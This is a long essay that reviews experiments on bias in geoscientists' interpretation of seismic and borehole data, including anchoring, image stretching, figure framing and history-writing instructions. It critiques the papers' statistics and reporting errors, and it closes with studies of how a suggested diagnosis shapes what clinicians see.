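Students and people with more than 15 years' experience gave wrong or unclear answers equally often, at 76%. That suggests that years of practice alone do not help much with an image shown without context. But because the 76% combines wrong and unclear answers, it may hide a difference between the two groups. Bond told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that geoscientists with more experience were more willing to identify and label features, whether or not they were right. If so, the veterans may have given more definite wrong answers and the students more unclear ones.

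Bond, Lunn and colleagues (2012), in *What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?*, examined 184 participants from academia and industry. According to Macrae, these were the people in the original group who had described themselves as structural geologists or proficient in structural geology, the study of how rocks deform. Just over a third of them got the right answer, which leaves roughly one in ten among the other 228. People with a master's degree or a doctorate did significantly better, regardless of how long they had worked.

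So knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered, but the 2012 paper is a second analysis of the same drawings, not a replication. The participants also rated their own ability, and people who are good at something may be quicker to call themselves proficient. Bond, Johnson and Ellis report in their summary of the analysis that expertise in a particular type of movement made no difference to whether the 184 got the right answer.

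Macrae, by contrast, found in his own survey of more than 700 geoscientists that experience had more influence on whether they produced a valid interpretation than their education or workplace did. But he scored them against the interpretations of six reference experts, while Bond and colleagues had a known model. Scoring against experts may favour people who have learned to think like experienced interpreters, even when the experts are wrong.

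### The same rocks seen through boreholes

At a workshop in Denver in 2012, Bond, Johnson and Ellis gave 19 geoscientists a different kind of data from the same geological model: the layers found in 11 boreholes, measurements from the surface and the usual thickness of each layer. Thirteen of them, or 69%, recognised the inversion, compared with 21% of those who had seen the seismic image. Another 26% drew thrust faults, the same share as with the seismic image.

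The improvement fits the idea that much of the disagreement came from the image. The borehole sheets identified the rock layers and faults, while participants with the seismic image had to find them in a noisy picture. Bond and colleagues suggest another reason, that people connecting isolated boreholes across white paper have to ask whether each connection makes geological sense. Someone looking at a seismic image can follow a bright band without asking that.

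The two groups had different backgrounds as well as different data. Most of the Denver group worked in mining, and 26% said they mainly dealt with rocks that had been through several phases of movement, whereas only 2% of the earlier group named inversion as their main field. The Denver group had also chosen to attend a workshop on how structures evolve, although they did the exercise before the teaching began. Because the group had only 19 people, the true success rate for geoscientists like them could plausibly be between about 46% and 85%. Randomly assigning geoscientists to one kind of data or the other would have made the comparison stronger.

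### Recent work on fractures

Evans, Shipton and colleagues (2025) later looked for similar disagreement in data that are much easier to see. For *How Good is Your Fracture Model?*, they gave geoscientists a drone photograph of exposed, fractured rock. Fractures matter to engineers because water, oil and gas can flow through them. The researchers compared how many fractures people marked, which way they ran, how densely they were packed and how they connected.

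Participants agreed on what Evans and colleagues call the "big stuff" but less on the detail. The conference abstract gives no figures, so we can't compare the size of the disagreement with that in the 2007 experiment. It does suggest that interpreters can differ even when they are looking at the rock itself rather than at echoes from it. But two people may mark different small fractures without either misreading the photograph, for example if one traces every hairline crack and the other only those long enough to carry water.

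### What a spread of answers can show

The 2007 experiment is good evidence of conceptual uncertainty. A company that asks one geologist for one interpretation gets only one of many possible answers and can't see how widely they vary. In *Recognize conceptual uncertainty and bias*, an interview with CSEG Recorder, Bond recommends having several people interpret the same data independently and then testing whether each interpretation is geologically plausible. She adds that this would not necessarily capture every possibility.

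In the same interview, Bond says she believes that anchoring plays a significant role in seismic interpretation and that people find it hard to move away from a model once they have made one. That may well be true, but the 412 drawings cannot be used to test it, because each participant made only one interpretation. The researchers did not record a first impression and then supply new evidence, so the study could not show whether participants revised too little.

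A wide spread of interpretations can have several other causes. Even readers who weigh the evidence perfectly will reach different answers if they start with different knowledge, and some will spend more effort than others. Bond treats participants' questions about where the image came from as a sign that they wanted a model to confirm, but a careful interpreter would ask the same thing. Nobody received a location, so the experiment did not test whether participants would have given it too much weight.

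Anchoring also wouldn't necessarily produce a spread of answers. Suppose the researchers had told all 412 people that the image came from the North Sea, and that most had settled on stretching and ignored the signs of compression. Their answers would have agreed closely, and most would have missed the inversion. Anchoring would then have narrowed the range of answers, and a wide range would have been a sign that people were thinking for themselves.

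To find anchoring in drawings like these, a researcher would need to know what each person decided first and whether it shaped the rest of the interpretation. Alcalde and colleagues looked for this link in the faults drawn by 161 students.

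## 161 students and the direction of the faults

Alcalde and colleagues gave the students a piece of a seismic section, about 15 kilometres long, from the Browse Basin in north-western Australia. Other geologists had interpreted it as a row of normal faults sloping down to the left, which may have formed when the crust stretched roughly 300 million years ago. Parts of the basin moved again later, so some inversion is possible.

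The students received none of this background. They had 15 to 30 minutes to draw the main faults on paper, as deep as they could, and then add a "sedimentary horizon to mark the displacement". A horizon is a line that follows one layer of rock. Where a fault breaks it, the step between the two ends shows which way the rock moved.

The students came from universities in the UK, France and Spain, and 126 of the 161 were undergraduates. More than 93% rated their own skill in structural geology and seismic interpretation as basic to good. The researchers chose only students because they wanted people with similar experience, so the results aren't direct evidence of how professionals behave.

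### Stretching the image

The researchers had set out to study a different influence, vertical stretching. Seismic sections are usually much wider than they are deep, so software and journals often stretch them. Stretching makes gentle slopes look steep and can make broken bands look continuous, and several geologists had warned that it misleads interpreters. Bond, one of the paper's seven authors, told CSEG Recorder that working alone at a screen, often with a stretched image, goes against the evidence on good practice.

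To test this, the researchers randomly assigned students to an image stretched to either two or four times its original height. They received 88 drawings on the first version and 72 on the second, then converted them all back to the original proportions to compare the slopes. In *Responses to Reviewer #1* (2019), their published reply to the paper's two reviewers, Alcalde and colleagues explain that they had expected the stretch to have a strong effect and turned to anchoring when it did not.

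### Three ways to read the bands

In this image, the clearest and most continuous bands slope down to the right. Breaks in those bands and patches of chaotic signal form lines that slope down to the left. Each student had to decide which features were faults and which were layers.

Alcalde and colleagues found three conceptual models in the drawings. Some students took the right-sloping bands as layers and the left-sloping breaks as faults. The layers then step down across each fault, like a row of tilted dominoes, which makes these normal faults. Other geologists had interpreted the section the same way.

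Other students interpreted the bands as faults. The layers then had to run in some other direction, so these students drew a horizon sloping to the left, often straight across the bands. Their faults are also normal, but they slope gently to the right.

The remaining model also has faults sloping to the right, but they are steeper and cut through places where the bands are weaker. These students kept the bands as layers and placed them in blocks between reverse faults, along which compression pushes rock upwards.

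The table covers the 119 students whose faults all sloped the same way. The column for unclear movement comes from subtracting the published counts.

| Direction the faults slope | Normal | Reverse | Movement unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 35 | 1 | 16 | 52 |
| Right | 24 | 31 | 12 | 67 |

Among students who showed the movement, 97% of those with left-sloping faults drew them as normal faults, compared with 44% of those with right-sloping faults. The stretch made almost no difference to the type of fault, with 32–33% of students drawing reverse faults in each version. Alcalde and colleagues conclude that early anchoring to a conceptual model affected the interpretations most and that the stretch had only a "subdued influence".

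The researchers explain the pattern by the order of the instructions, which put the faults first. A student picked out a feature, called it a fault and became attached to its direction, then fitted the horizon to that choice, even if the horizon had to cut across the bands. The researchers also think students would accept only so much conflict. Reverse faults sloping to the left would have needed horizons that very obviously cut the bands, and only one student drew such faults. That student marked the movement with arrows and did not trace a layer across the fault.

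### Checking the counts

Some of the published counts contradict each other. Alcalde and colleagues report that 28 students drew right-sloping faults on the image that was twice as tall. They also report that 17 students drew right-sloping reverse faults on that image, and that these made up 53% of the students who showed the movement. That means 32 students showed the movement, more than the 28 who drew right-sloping faults.

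The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two images' labels in the counts of fault direction. In the paper's first version, *Fault interpretation in a vertically exaggerated seismic section* by Alcalde, Bond and colleagues, the headings of a chart assign the 88 drawings to the taller image and the 72 to the other. The text assigns them the other way round. The table below shows the effect of swapping the labels back. The number of students who drew all their faults in one direction comes from the published percentages.

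| Students who | Twice as tall, as published | Four times as tall, as published | Twice as tall, labels swapped | Four times as tall, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a drawing | 88 | 72 | 88 | 72 |
| Drew all faults in one direction | 53 (60%) | 66 (92%) | 66 (75%) | 53 (74%) |
| Drew them sloping right | 28 | 39 | 39 | 28 |
| Also showed the movement | 32 (114%) | 23 (59%) | 32 (82%) | 23 (82%) |

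Swapping the labels removes the impossible figure and makes the two groups' completion rates almost identical. The labels were therefore very likely swapped, although only the original drawings could confirm this.

The correction reverses one minor finding. As published, right-sloping faults were more common on the taller image (59%) than on the less stretched one (53%). Alcalde and colleagues suggest that extra height might make the right-sloping bands look more dominant, which would be consistent with the published result. The correction swaps the image labels, so right-sloping faults were more common on the less stretched image.

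A six-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a true difference of around 20 points. The counts are therefore weaker evidence that stretching doesn't matter than the conclusion suggests.

The paper has other slips. The two groups add up to 160 students, not 161. The number of excluded drawings is 15 in the text but 41 in one of the captions, and only 41 gives the total of 119. The researchers counted 61 undergraduates and 99 postgraduates in the first version of the paper, but 126 and 35 in the published one.

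Alcalde and colleagues also report the slopes inconsistently. Their text gives right-sloping reverse faults a median slope of 22° on the taller image and 16° on the other, the largest effect of stretching they report for any of the three models. Their table lists those two values under left-sloping normal faults, so it is unclear which faults the stretch affected.

The main result holds despite these problems. The totals for direction and movement are consistent with each other, and they differ by at most one student from a separate breakdown in the reply to the reviewers.

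### Did the first choice fix the rest?

The researchers randomised the stretch, but each student chose the direction of the faults after looking at the image, as part of their answer. The difference between 97% and 44% therefore compares groups that students sorted themselves into, and it may have nothing to do with anchoring. Although it is larger than the difference between the two stretched images, it does not show that anchoring had more influence than stretching.

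The geometry of the image could produce the same link without anchoring. If the faults slope to the left, the layers can follow the clear bands, and the movement is then normal. Reverse movement on left-sloping faults would need layers that are hard to find anywhere in the image, and Alcalde and colleagues call that combination "largely impossible, given the reflection seismic characteristics of the data". Students who committed to nothing early, tried every combination of faults and layers, and kept one that fit would therefore also draw almost no left-sloping reverse faults.

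Among students with right-sloping faults, 31 drew reverse faults and 24 drew normal ones, so the direction did little to determine the type. If the first choice of direction had fixed the rest of the interpretation, one type should have dominated. The researchers could answer that these students anchored on a particular feature, such as a bright band, and not on a direction. But the only evidence of that first choice is the finished drawing, so almost any internally consistent drawing would then count as evidence of anchoring.

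The drawings in which the horizon cuts across the bands are the best evidence of anchoring in the paper. In these drawings, a later part of the interpretation conflicts with the image, but the student left the faults unchanged. Anchoring could explain this, but the student could also have run out of time, not known that layers usually follow the bands, or noticed the conflict and had no better idea. Alcalde and colleagues do not report how many drawings have this conflict.

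The missing answers may matter too. Of the students who drew left-sloping faults, 31% did not clearly show the movement, compared with 18% of those who drew right-sloping faults. The researchers suspect that some of the left-sloping faults were "dubious" and that the students who drew them did not complete a horizon. Some of these students may have looked for a horizon that fitted their faults, found none and stopped. If so, they noticed the kind of conflict that an anchored student would be expected to ignore, but the comparison of 97% with 44% leaves them out.

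Textbooks usually show normal faults sloping at 45° to 60°, but the students' sloped at only 14° to 30° after Alcalde and colleagues converted them to estimated true angles. The researchers take this as a sign that the image and the chosen model confirmed each other and that textbook knowledge had little influence.

However, the students were looking at a stretched image. A fault that slopes at 21° in the original proportions slopes at about 57° on a sheet four times as tall, so students who judged by eye may have thought they were drawing textbook faults. The stretching can't explain all the drawings, since a fault at 10° would still have looked too shallow, at about 35°. But it makes the angles poor evidence of what the students were thinking.

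### The public review

The journal *Solid Earth* published the first version of the paper in May 2019, two signed reviews in June, and the researchers' reply in August. Both reviewers found the subject important but doubted that the experiment had shown anchoring.

Botter (2019), in *Interactive comment on "Fault interpretation in a vertically exaggerated seismic section"*, was "a bit dubious" about the claim. The students had only 15 to 30 minutes, so they might not have had time to come up with a second model. Botter asked whether they would have updated their interpretation if the researchers had given them more data or context after the first attempt, and whether anyone could call a model anchored without knowing that.

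Botter also asked how a conceptual model relates to an interpretation. In the manuscript, the model sometimes seemed to shape the drawing and sometimes to result from it. This is a serious problem for the argument because the researchers inferred each student's model from the finished drawing. They need separate evidence that the model came first before they can use it to explain the drawing.

Tamara (2019), in a second *Interactive comment on "Fault interpretation in a vertically exaggerated seismic section"*, was more critical. The manuscript introduced anchoring with an example in which interpreters receive new data and see no need to change their minds, as in Rankey and Mitchell's experiment. Tamara pointed out that these students received no new data, and that nobody knew where on the image each student had started or whether any had changed their minds. Tamara added that horizons cutting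 across the bands might simply show a poor understanding of seismic interpretation, and concluded that the experiment was "unlikely to support a discussion on anchoring and bias".

In a margin note, Tamara challenged a statement that there was no evidence of any participant switching from one interpretation to another. "What would you expect to see if this had happened?" he wrote. A finished drawing may not show an idea that the student gave up. The researchers removed the statement, but Tamara's question applies equally to a conclusion they kept, that there was no evidence of students reassessing their first model when the data did not fit.

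Alcalde and colleagues conceded in *Responses to Reviewer #1* that they had inferred anchoring from the task and its outcome, without giving anyone additional data. They defended the inference by comparing it with Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which people also received a starting value and no further information. On this view, a student's first choice of fault serves as the starting value.

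The comparison fails in an important way because the students chose their first fault based on something they saw in the image, whereas the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Letting that choice guide the rest of the drawing is reasonable to some extent, but the experiment has no benchmark for how much influence is too much.

Tamara suggested that the researchers state their preferred interpretation, but they declined because they wanted to avoid talking about "right" and "wrong" interpretations. That is sensible when an image is ambiguous, and the existing interpretation of the section is not ground truth. Without a known answer, however, they could not check whether particular first choices misled students, or show that sticking with a first model made anyone less accurate.

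The researchers replied that the drawings had several faults and only one horizon, which suggested that students had followed the instructions about the order of work. But a student who drew the horizon first would have produced the same combination. The researchers defended the students' skill by noting that all of them had some experience of seismic interpretation and almost none had drawn the least plausible combination. This makes complete ignorance unlikely, but students could still have been wrong about which bands were layers.

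Tamara had also asked them to separate the results by experience, and they found similar patterns among undergraduates and postgraduates. Right-sloping reverse faults made up 32% of the undergraduates' classifiable drawings and 43% of the postgraduates'. The comparison included only 21 postgraduates, so that gap amounts to about two people, and the analysis could have detected only a very large effect of training.

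Tamara also objected to the stated amounts of stretch. The vertical axis of the image is time, so its true proportions depend on how fast sound travels through the rock. The researchers assumed 3,000 metres per second when they converted the faults to depth, which makes the fault gradients about one and a half times those in the image they treated as unstretched. By that reckoning, that image was squashed, and the two versions were stretched by about 1.3 and 2.7, not 2 and 4. The random comparison remains valid because one image was still twice as tall as the other, but the distortion was milder than the labels suggest.

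In both versions of the paper, the researchers write that they do not know how individual participants arrived at their chosen model and cannot be sure that everyone drew the faults first. They changed the title, replacing "evidence of conceptual model uncertainty and anchoring" with a description of an experiment "analysing the impact" of anchoring. The abstract still presents anchoring as the strongest influence on the interpretations. According to the journal's record for Alcalde and colleagues, the editor accepted the revised paper on 30 August 2019, eleven days after the reply, subject to technical corrections.

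### Testing the first interpretation directly

Alcalde's work on the paper was supported by a research grant for a project that planned a much better test of anchoring. According to the University of Aberdeen, the project ran from March 2015 to May 2016. Researchers would release additional data during an interpretation exercise, some supporting a person's original interpretation and some contradicting it. They planned to measure how long people kept their first prediction despite contrary evidence and how confident they felt. They would also compare people who received the data in stages with people who had all of it from the start.

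This staged-release design includes the comparison group that Rankey and Mitchell's experiment lacked. The university lists the project as finished, but its description covers only the plan, not the results. The 2019 experiment did not use staged release.

The Browse Basin image would suit such a test. The students saw only part of a longer section, and Alcalde and colleagues note that the full section would have given them context for the gently sloping normal faults. Researchers could give one group the short piece, collect their drawings, and then show them the full section and invite revisions. The other group would have the full section from the start.

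Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the second group ended up drawing left-sloping normal faults and only 50% of the first group did. The first group would have used the same evidence less well, and the 20-point gap would measure how much starting with the short piece hurt their results. With 80 students in each group, about the same total as in 2019, a study would find a true difference of that size statistically significant about three times in four. If both groups ended at 70%, any first impressions would have done no lasting harm, however firmly students had held them.

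Drawing an interpretation may commit people to it, so a third group could study the short piece for the same length of time without drawing anything. If only the students who drew were slow to change their interpretation, the cause would be the commitment rather than the first look.

A simpler experiment could test the sequence that Alcalde and colleagues propose. Half the students would draw the faults first, as in 2019, and the other half the horizon. Students who begin with a horizon would probably follow the clear bands, and the faults that fit those bands most easily are normal and slope to the left. If the first choice determines the rest, left-sloping normal faults should be more common in that group. If both groups produced the same mix of drawings, the order would not matter much, and the image itself would better explain the link between the faults' direction and their movement.

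## Three experiments that changed what geoscientists saw or were told

The students who drew faults in the Browse Basin image chose their own starting point, so nobody could separate its influence from that of the image. In three other experiments, the researchers intervened by teaching students a course, altering the look of published figures, or telling some geologists to explain how the rocks in an image had formed and moved. None of these experiments gave people a first interpretation and then new evidence, so they provide more evidence about other influences and possible remedies than about anchoring.

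### A two-week course

In *The importance of structural model availability on seismic interpretation*, Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2017) asked about 70 master's students at the University of Aberdeen to interpret a seismic image before and after a two-week, 72-hour course in structural geology. They told the students to pay special attention to a large fault near the middle of the image.

The researchers suspected availability bias, so they counted the faults illustrated in ten common textbooks to find out which kinds students had probably seen most. The bracketed numbers below come from the published percentages.

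| Type of fault | Textbook illustrations | Drawings before the course | Drawings after the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 49% (36) | 42% (36) |
| Reverse | 40% | 26% (19) | 12% (10) |
| Inversion | 1% | 23% (17) | 39% (33) |
| Strike-slip | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Unclear | | 1% (1) | 7% (6) |

Normal faults were the most common type in both the textbooks and the drawings, and Alcalde and colleagues suggest that people drew them so often because the textbooks show them so often. The other fault types fit that idea badly. Inversion made up 1% of the textbook faults but 23% of the first drawings, and reverse faults were much rarer in the drawings than in the books. The image itself may explain why normal faults were drawn so often. The researchers thank two oil companies for data from the Gulf of Suez, which formed as the crust stretched. If the image came from there, a normal fault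 was a sensible answer.

They conclude that students drew a greater range of fault types and shapes after the course. The evidence for a greater range of types is weak. The same number of drawings showed normal faults before and after the course, and the main change was from reverse faults to inversion. Two classifiable drawings picked at random would have shown the same type 38% of the time before the course and 40% of the time afterwards.

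The evidence for shape and position is better. In the introductory chapters of the textbooks, 75% of the faults were straight. After the course, students drew faults that curved more in the deepest part of the image, and they disagreed more about where the fault ran. The band containing the middle half of the drawn faults was 85 metres wider on average and 320 metres wider at the bottom. Below about 3 kilometres the image is poor, so students had to rely more on their idea of what a fault looks like.

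### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

The students saw the same image twice, so they may have thought about it in between, discussed it with each other, or done better with practice. No group repeated the exercise without taking the course. The second round also produced 12 more drawings than the first, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

If the course did cause the change, it may have done so by making inversion easier to remember, as the researchers suggest, or by making students better at recognising its signs. The course taught them to distinguish stretching from compression by comparing the height of a layer near the fault with its usual level in the region. The researchers chose not to judge whether the second set of drawings was better, because they thought this would be subjective, so we can't tell whether the students learned to see more or just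 to expect something else.

The course material doesn't settle the matter either. Normal faults made up 56% of the examples in the lectures, and inversion only 6%. The practical exercises contained just 22 faults, and the published counts of them are inconsistent. The text lists seven reverse faults and five inversions, but the table lists one reverse fault and nine inversions. If the table is right, the exercises had more inversions than reverse faults, and the students also favoured inversion over reverse faults afterwards.

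The results provide a little evidence about anchoring. If students had anchored strongly on the interpretations they had already committed to, their second drawings would have resembled their first. If all 73 original drawings came from students who drew again, at least nine of the 19 who first drew reverse faults must have changed their interpretation. But two weeks of teaching is a much stronger influence than data from a new well, and the researchers did not report how individual students changed.

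### How a figure looks

Geologists often first see an interpretation in someone else's figure. Alcalde, Bond and Randle, in *Framing bias*, tested whether a figure's appearance affects how much people trust the interpretation it shows. In 2016 they asked 761 people online, most of them with a background in geology or geophysics, to rate their confidence in published interpretations from 1 to 10. Each interpretation appeared next to the original seismic image.

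The researchers varied eight features of the figures and tested each feature on two images. They randomly assigned participants to sets of figures, so that different people rated the two versions of a figure. This design is stronger than the training study's, because practice cannot explain a difference between the versions.

Readers need to correct the published table of average ratings before using the results. For the first image in the test of wording, the table gives 6.57 for a version with firm labels such as "fault" and 3.54 for a version with question marks. That would be a huge effect, but the statistical test for the same comparison gives p = 0.97, which means almost no difference.

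The two would agree if someone had swapped the image numbers on the rows for the question-mark versions. The ratings would then be 6.57 and 6.58 for the first image, and 3.87 and 3.54 for the second. Participants' written comments support this, since they praised the first image's interpretation about equally often in both versions and rarely praised the second's in either. The same correction makes the averages fit the p-values for the other features in the table below, except in the first row, which fits reasonably well either way and appears as published. The table leaves out continuous and dashed lines because their labels are too muddled to match with the ratings, but neither comparison was significant.

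| Versions compared | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic data or blank paper behind the interpretation | 5.84 v 5.38 (p = 0.04) | 6.20 v 5.30 (p = 0.002) |
| Seismic data in colour or grey | 6.02 v 5.57 (p = 0.08) | 5.09 v 4.39 (p = 0.004) |
| Digital or hand-drawn interpretation | 6.69 v 6.16 (p = 0.01) | 4.97 v 4.79 (p = 0.53) |
| Firm labels or question marks | 6.57 v 6.58 (p = 0.97) | 3.87 v 3.54 (p = 0.17) |
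| Coloured or black lines | 6.22 v 6.36 (p = 0.58) | 3.90 v 4.06 (p = 0.54) |
| Thick or thin lines | 5.13 v 5.06 (p = 0.79) | 4.68 v 4.82 (p = 0.59) |
| Strong or weak contrast | 6.26 v 6.33 (p = 0.76) | 5.76 v 5.58 (p = 0.50) |

Only the seismic background made a significant difference on both images. As published, it raised confidence by 0.46 and 0.90 points. If the labels in that row are also wrong, the gains were 0.54 and 0.82, and the conclusion is the same. The p-values imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, so the standardised differences were roughly 0.2 to 0.45.

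The correction also removes an odd result reported by Alcalde and colleagues, that people trusted the second image more when its interpretation was hand-drawn. The corrected ratings are 4.79 for the hand-drawn version and 4.97 for the digital one.

In the test of wording, the choice of image affected ratings far more than the presentation did. The two images differed by about three points, while the question marks changed the ratings by a third of a point at most. Question marks didn't significantly reduce trust, and 21 participants praised them in their comments. Geologists can apparently show uncertainty in a figure without losing much trust.

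Greater confidence in the versions shown on top of the seismic data isn't necessarily a bias. All participants had the same information, because the original image was beside the interpretation, but the lines were easier to check when they lay on top of the data. One participant wondered whether someone had removed the background "to hide some interpretation problems". The correct interpretations weren't known, so the researchers could not tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

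The participants also rated interpretations without making their own, and everyone saw one, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing someone else's lines stops a geologist from seeing alternatives. To test that, researchers would have to ask some people to interpret the bare image and others to do so after seeing a published interpretation.

### Asking for the history

The instruction experiment in *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, by Macrae, Bond and colleagues, began with a survey of how 444 experienced geoscientists had interpreted a real seismic image from the North Sea. People who wrote about geological time, such as when a layer formed relative to a fault, tended to score higher, with an odds ratio of 4.46 after allowing for the other significant factors. But this may be because good interpreters write about time more often.

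To find out whether it helps to think about geological evolution, meaning how the rocks formed and moved over time, Macrae ran workshops at four oil and gas companies in 2011 with 49 geoscientists who had not taken part in the survey. He asked 24 of them to interpret the whole image. He gave the other 25 the same task but told them to focus on the section's geological evolution and summarise it in writing. Both groups had 35 minutes.

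The image had no known answer, so the researchers scored the drawings against experts' interpretations. They recruited six leading specialists, but one could not reduce an interpretation to a list of features. Each of the other five listed between six and nine features essential to their own interpretation, such as a layer of salt at a certain level or a normal fault that stopped above a particular horizon. A participant's score was the number of features their drawing shared with the expert list it matched best.

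The score therefore measures agreement with at least one expert, not accuracy. Four of the five experts thought the crust had stretched and the fifth saw mainly sideways movement, so a participant could score well with either view. Macrae and colleagues say that every valid interpretation they found was at least partly covered by the experts.

The group that had to explain the history scored 4.12 features on average, compared with 2.54 for the control group (p = 0.002). In his thesis, Macrae gives standard deviations of 1.77 for the control group and 1.86 for the other, which makes the standardised difference about 0.87. Using the standard deviation of 1.5 from the larger survey would give roughly 1.05, but 0.87 is the better estimate because it uses the spread among the people in the experiment. With so few participants, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 1.5.

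### How managers formed the groups

Macrae and colleagues call this a randomised controlled trial, but they asked a manager at each company to assign people to groups at random while keeping the groups' experience about equal. Those instructions conflict, and nobody recorded how the managers followed them. The managers did not know what the experiment was testing, so they had no obvious reason to favour one group.

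The control group had a median of 20.5 years' experience and included four specialists in structural geology, while the other group had a median of 14 years and no specialists. In the survey, specialists had scored higher than people with basic knowledge of the subject, so this imbalance should have helped the control group, which makes the result more convincing. The managers could still have created differences that nobody measured, for example by putting the more careful people together.

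At one workshop, a manager announced that he or she was moving people to balance experience, which might have discouraged the less experienced. Macrae checked the scores of the five people there with under ten years' experience and found that only one, in the control group, had scored lower than expected.

### How explaining a history could expose a bad first model

Interpreters can match features one at a time without checking that they fit together. In a seismic image that shows inversion, like the one in the 2007 survey of 412 geoscientists, deep layers may still step down across the fault while layers near the top step up. A geologist who settles early on stretching could draw normal faults at depth and give little thought to the upper layers. Writing out the geological history in order makes the upper layers harder to overlook, because stretching alone does not explain why they rose.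 The geologist then has to add a phase of compression or look at the image again.

If this happens, the exercise would work against anchoring, because people would test the whole conceptual model instead of only looking for more features that fit it. Wilson and colleagues describe two imaginary participants, one who finds a reasonable history and grows more certain, and another who cannot find one and tries a different interpretation.

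Some remarks and observations from the workshops fit this account. One participant said that considering the history showed that the image was "not as simple as I thought it was". At the last workshop, a doctoral student watched ten participants. The control group started colouring almost immediately, while the others took time to think, often stopped to look back at the image and seemed puzzled.

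But nobody recorded what the participants thought at first, so we can't tell whether anyone abandoned a bad first model. People who had to write a summary may instead have scored higher because they reported more of what they had already seen. Macrae counted words as well as drawn lines, so a single word such as "salt" could earn a point, and some people in that group named features only in their summary. In the control group, 12 of the 24 participants wrote nothing.

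The choice of features may have added to this. One expert listed a tilting of the whole region at a particular time, and another listed an earlier phase of movement. Both are about history, so people who had to write a history were more likely to mention them. The scorer probably also knew which group each sheet came from, because the instructions were printed on it.

A fairer comparison would have the control group write a summary of the same length about something else, such as which features they found and where. Scorers could count only what appeared in the drawings, without seeing the instructions each participant received. If the group that wrote a history still did better, its advantage would be much less likely to come from merely writing more.

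The results within the instructed group are also ambiguous. Only 14 of the 25 people wrote a history, and they scored 4.71 on average. The other 11 explained or described their interpretation instead and averaged 3.36. The difference was not statistically significant, and the people who wrote a history may already have been better interpreters. The 11 who did not write one scored somewhat higher than the control group, which would make sense if writing any explanation helps.

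### Believing that one has considered the history

In a questionnaire after the exercise, 83% of the control group said they had considered the geological evolution of their interpretation, but only one person had done so by the researchers' definition. Macrae and colleagues take this as a sign that people need to write the geological history down, because they may think they are considering it when they are not.

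The gap is large partly because the researchers counted only participants who left clear evidence on the paper of how the large structures changed over time, such as a list of steps or a series of sketches, whereas the questionnaire was about what people had thought about. The researchers acknowledge that some may have considered the history in their heads. Others may have meant the timing of a single fault. The finding shows that a company can't tell from an interpreter's assurance whether anyone has checked the history, but not that 19 people were mistaken about their own thinking.

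Macrae also used the survey to test whether people anchored on the kind of geology they usually worked with. If they did, those who mostly worked on salt should have seen more salt. Five of these 31 people (16%) marked salt or shale in the image, compared with 18% of all respondents. He found no evidence of this kind of anchoring, but notes that he did not test for other kinds. Several workshop participants still believed that it affects them. One described looking first for normal faults and said that this "takes you down a path".

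### Remedies that rely on the geologist and remedies that don't

In their 2019 review, Wilson and colleagues divide remedies for bias into those that change the person and those that change the setting the person works in. The first kind includes courses and advice to consider several hypotheses, advice the geologist Thomas Chamberlin was already giving in 1890. These remedies are hard to use because geologists have to notice that they need one, want to use it, pick the right one and apply it correctly, often while tired or busy.

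The reviewers therefore prefer changes to the setting, including "nudges", which steer people towards a better choice without removing any options. They treat the instruction to explain the geological history as a nudge, but it is only loosely comparable to the nudges they cite as evidence. Those come from organ donation, retirement savings and healthy eating, where a default can work on people who give it no thought. Writing a geological history takes effort, and 11 of the 25 people told to do so did not.

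Warnings about bias have often failed to prevent it. In a 2010 experiment by Polson and Curtis, described in the review, four experts estimated the probability that a fault existed, learned about common biases, and could then revise their estimates. When they had to agree on an answer, the group moved towards one member's opinion. With four people, the experiment shows only that a warning can fail. Moving towards a colleague's opinion is also sensible if that colleague has the best argument. Wilson and colleagues suggest showing the group the average of its members' separate estimates, so that members can see how far their consensus has moved from it.

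They also propose software that would spot possible mistakes while a geologist works. Movement along a simple normal fault is usually greatest near the middle and shrinks towards the ends, so a program could track it from one slice of a seismic survey to the next, flag a slice that breaks the pattern and suggest alternatives. For mapping fractures, they imagine a drone that steers towards places likely to show fractures running in new directions, since geologists may keep sampling the kind they found first. The review illustrates both ideas with invented data and reports no trial of either.

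## Clinicians given a diagnosis before they read the signs

Psychologists at McMaster University in Canada gave doctors and medical students an interpretation and then asked them to read the image themselves, which none of the geological experiments did. The participants saw photographs of patients, chest X-rays or electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), along with a suggested diagnosis or a short patient history. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

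### Changed conclusions and changed signs

A suggested diagnosis can change which signs a doctor reports, as well as the conclusion the doctor draws from them. Mumps swells the glands in front of the ears, while Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder, gives patients a round, "moon-shaped" face. A doctor who expects Cushing's disease may look at a boy with mumps and write down a moon-shaped face. The notes then contain an observation that supports the wrong diagnosis, and a colleague who reads them can't tell that the diagnosis came before the observation.

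A wrongly reported sign can also affect treatment directly. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, give the example of a collapsed area of lung, which may call for physiotherapy whatever disease caused it.

A suggestion can also help people notice signs that are really there. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000), Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman showed students and experts photographs of patients, each with a key sign of the illness clearly visible. Three quarters of the photographs came from textbooks. Both groups' diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% when the researchers described the signs in words.

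LeBlanc's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (2000), describes another experiment from the same study. Students who had the correct diagnosis in mind reported 20% more of the visible signs than students the researchers told to avoid any diagnosis. They did not report more signs that were typical of the disease but absent from the photograph. When the researchers asked directly about particular signs, students without a diagnosis rated them just as likely to be present as the other students did. The correct diagnosis seems to have helped students know where to look.

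### Textbook photographs with a true or false diagnosis

LeBlanc wanted to know whether a false diagnosis would make people report signs that were not there. With Norman and Brooks, LeBlanc published two three-page papers on the effect, *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2001) and *Believing is seeing* (2002). LeBlanc's thesis gives a much longer account.

The main experiment used eight head-and-shoulders photographs, each considered a classic example of a disease. Each came with a one- or two-sentence history and a "tentative diagnosis". These suggested the correct disease for half of the photographs and a plausible alternative, devised by a specialist in internal medicine, for the other half. The researchers swapped the halves between groups, so every photograph appeared with both diagnoses. Participants listed every clinically important sign they could see and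 then rated how likely each diagnosis was.

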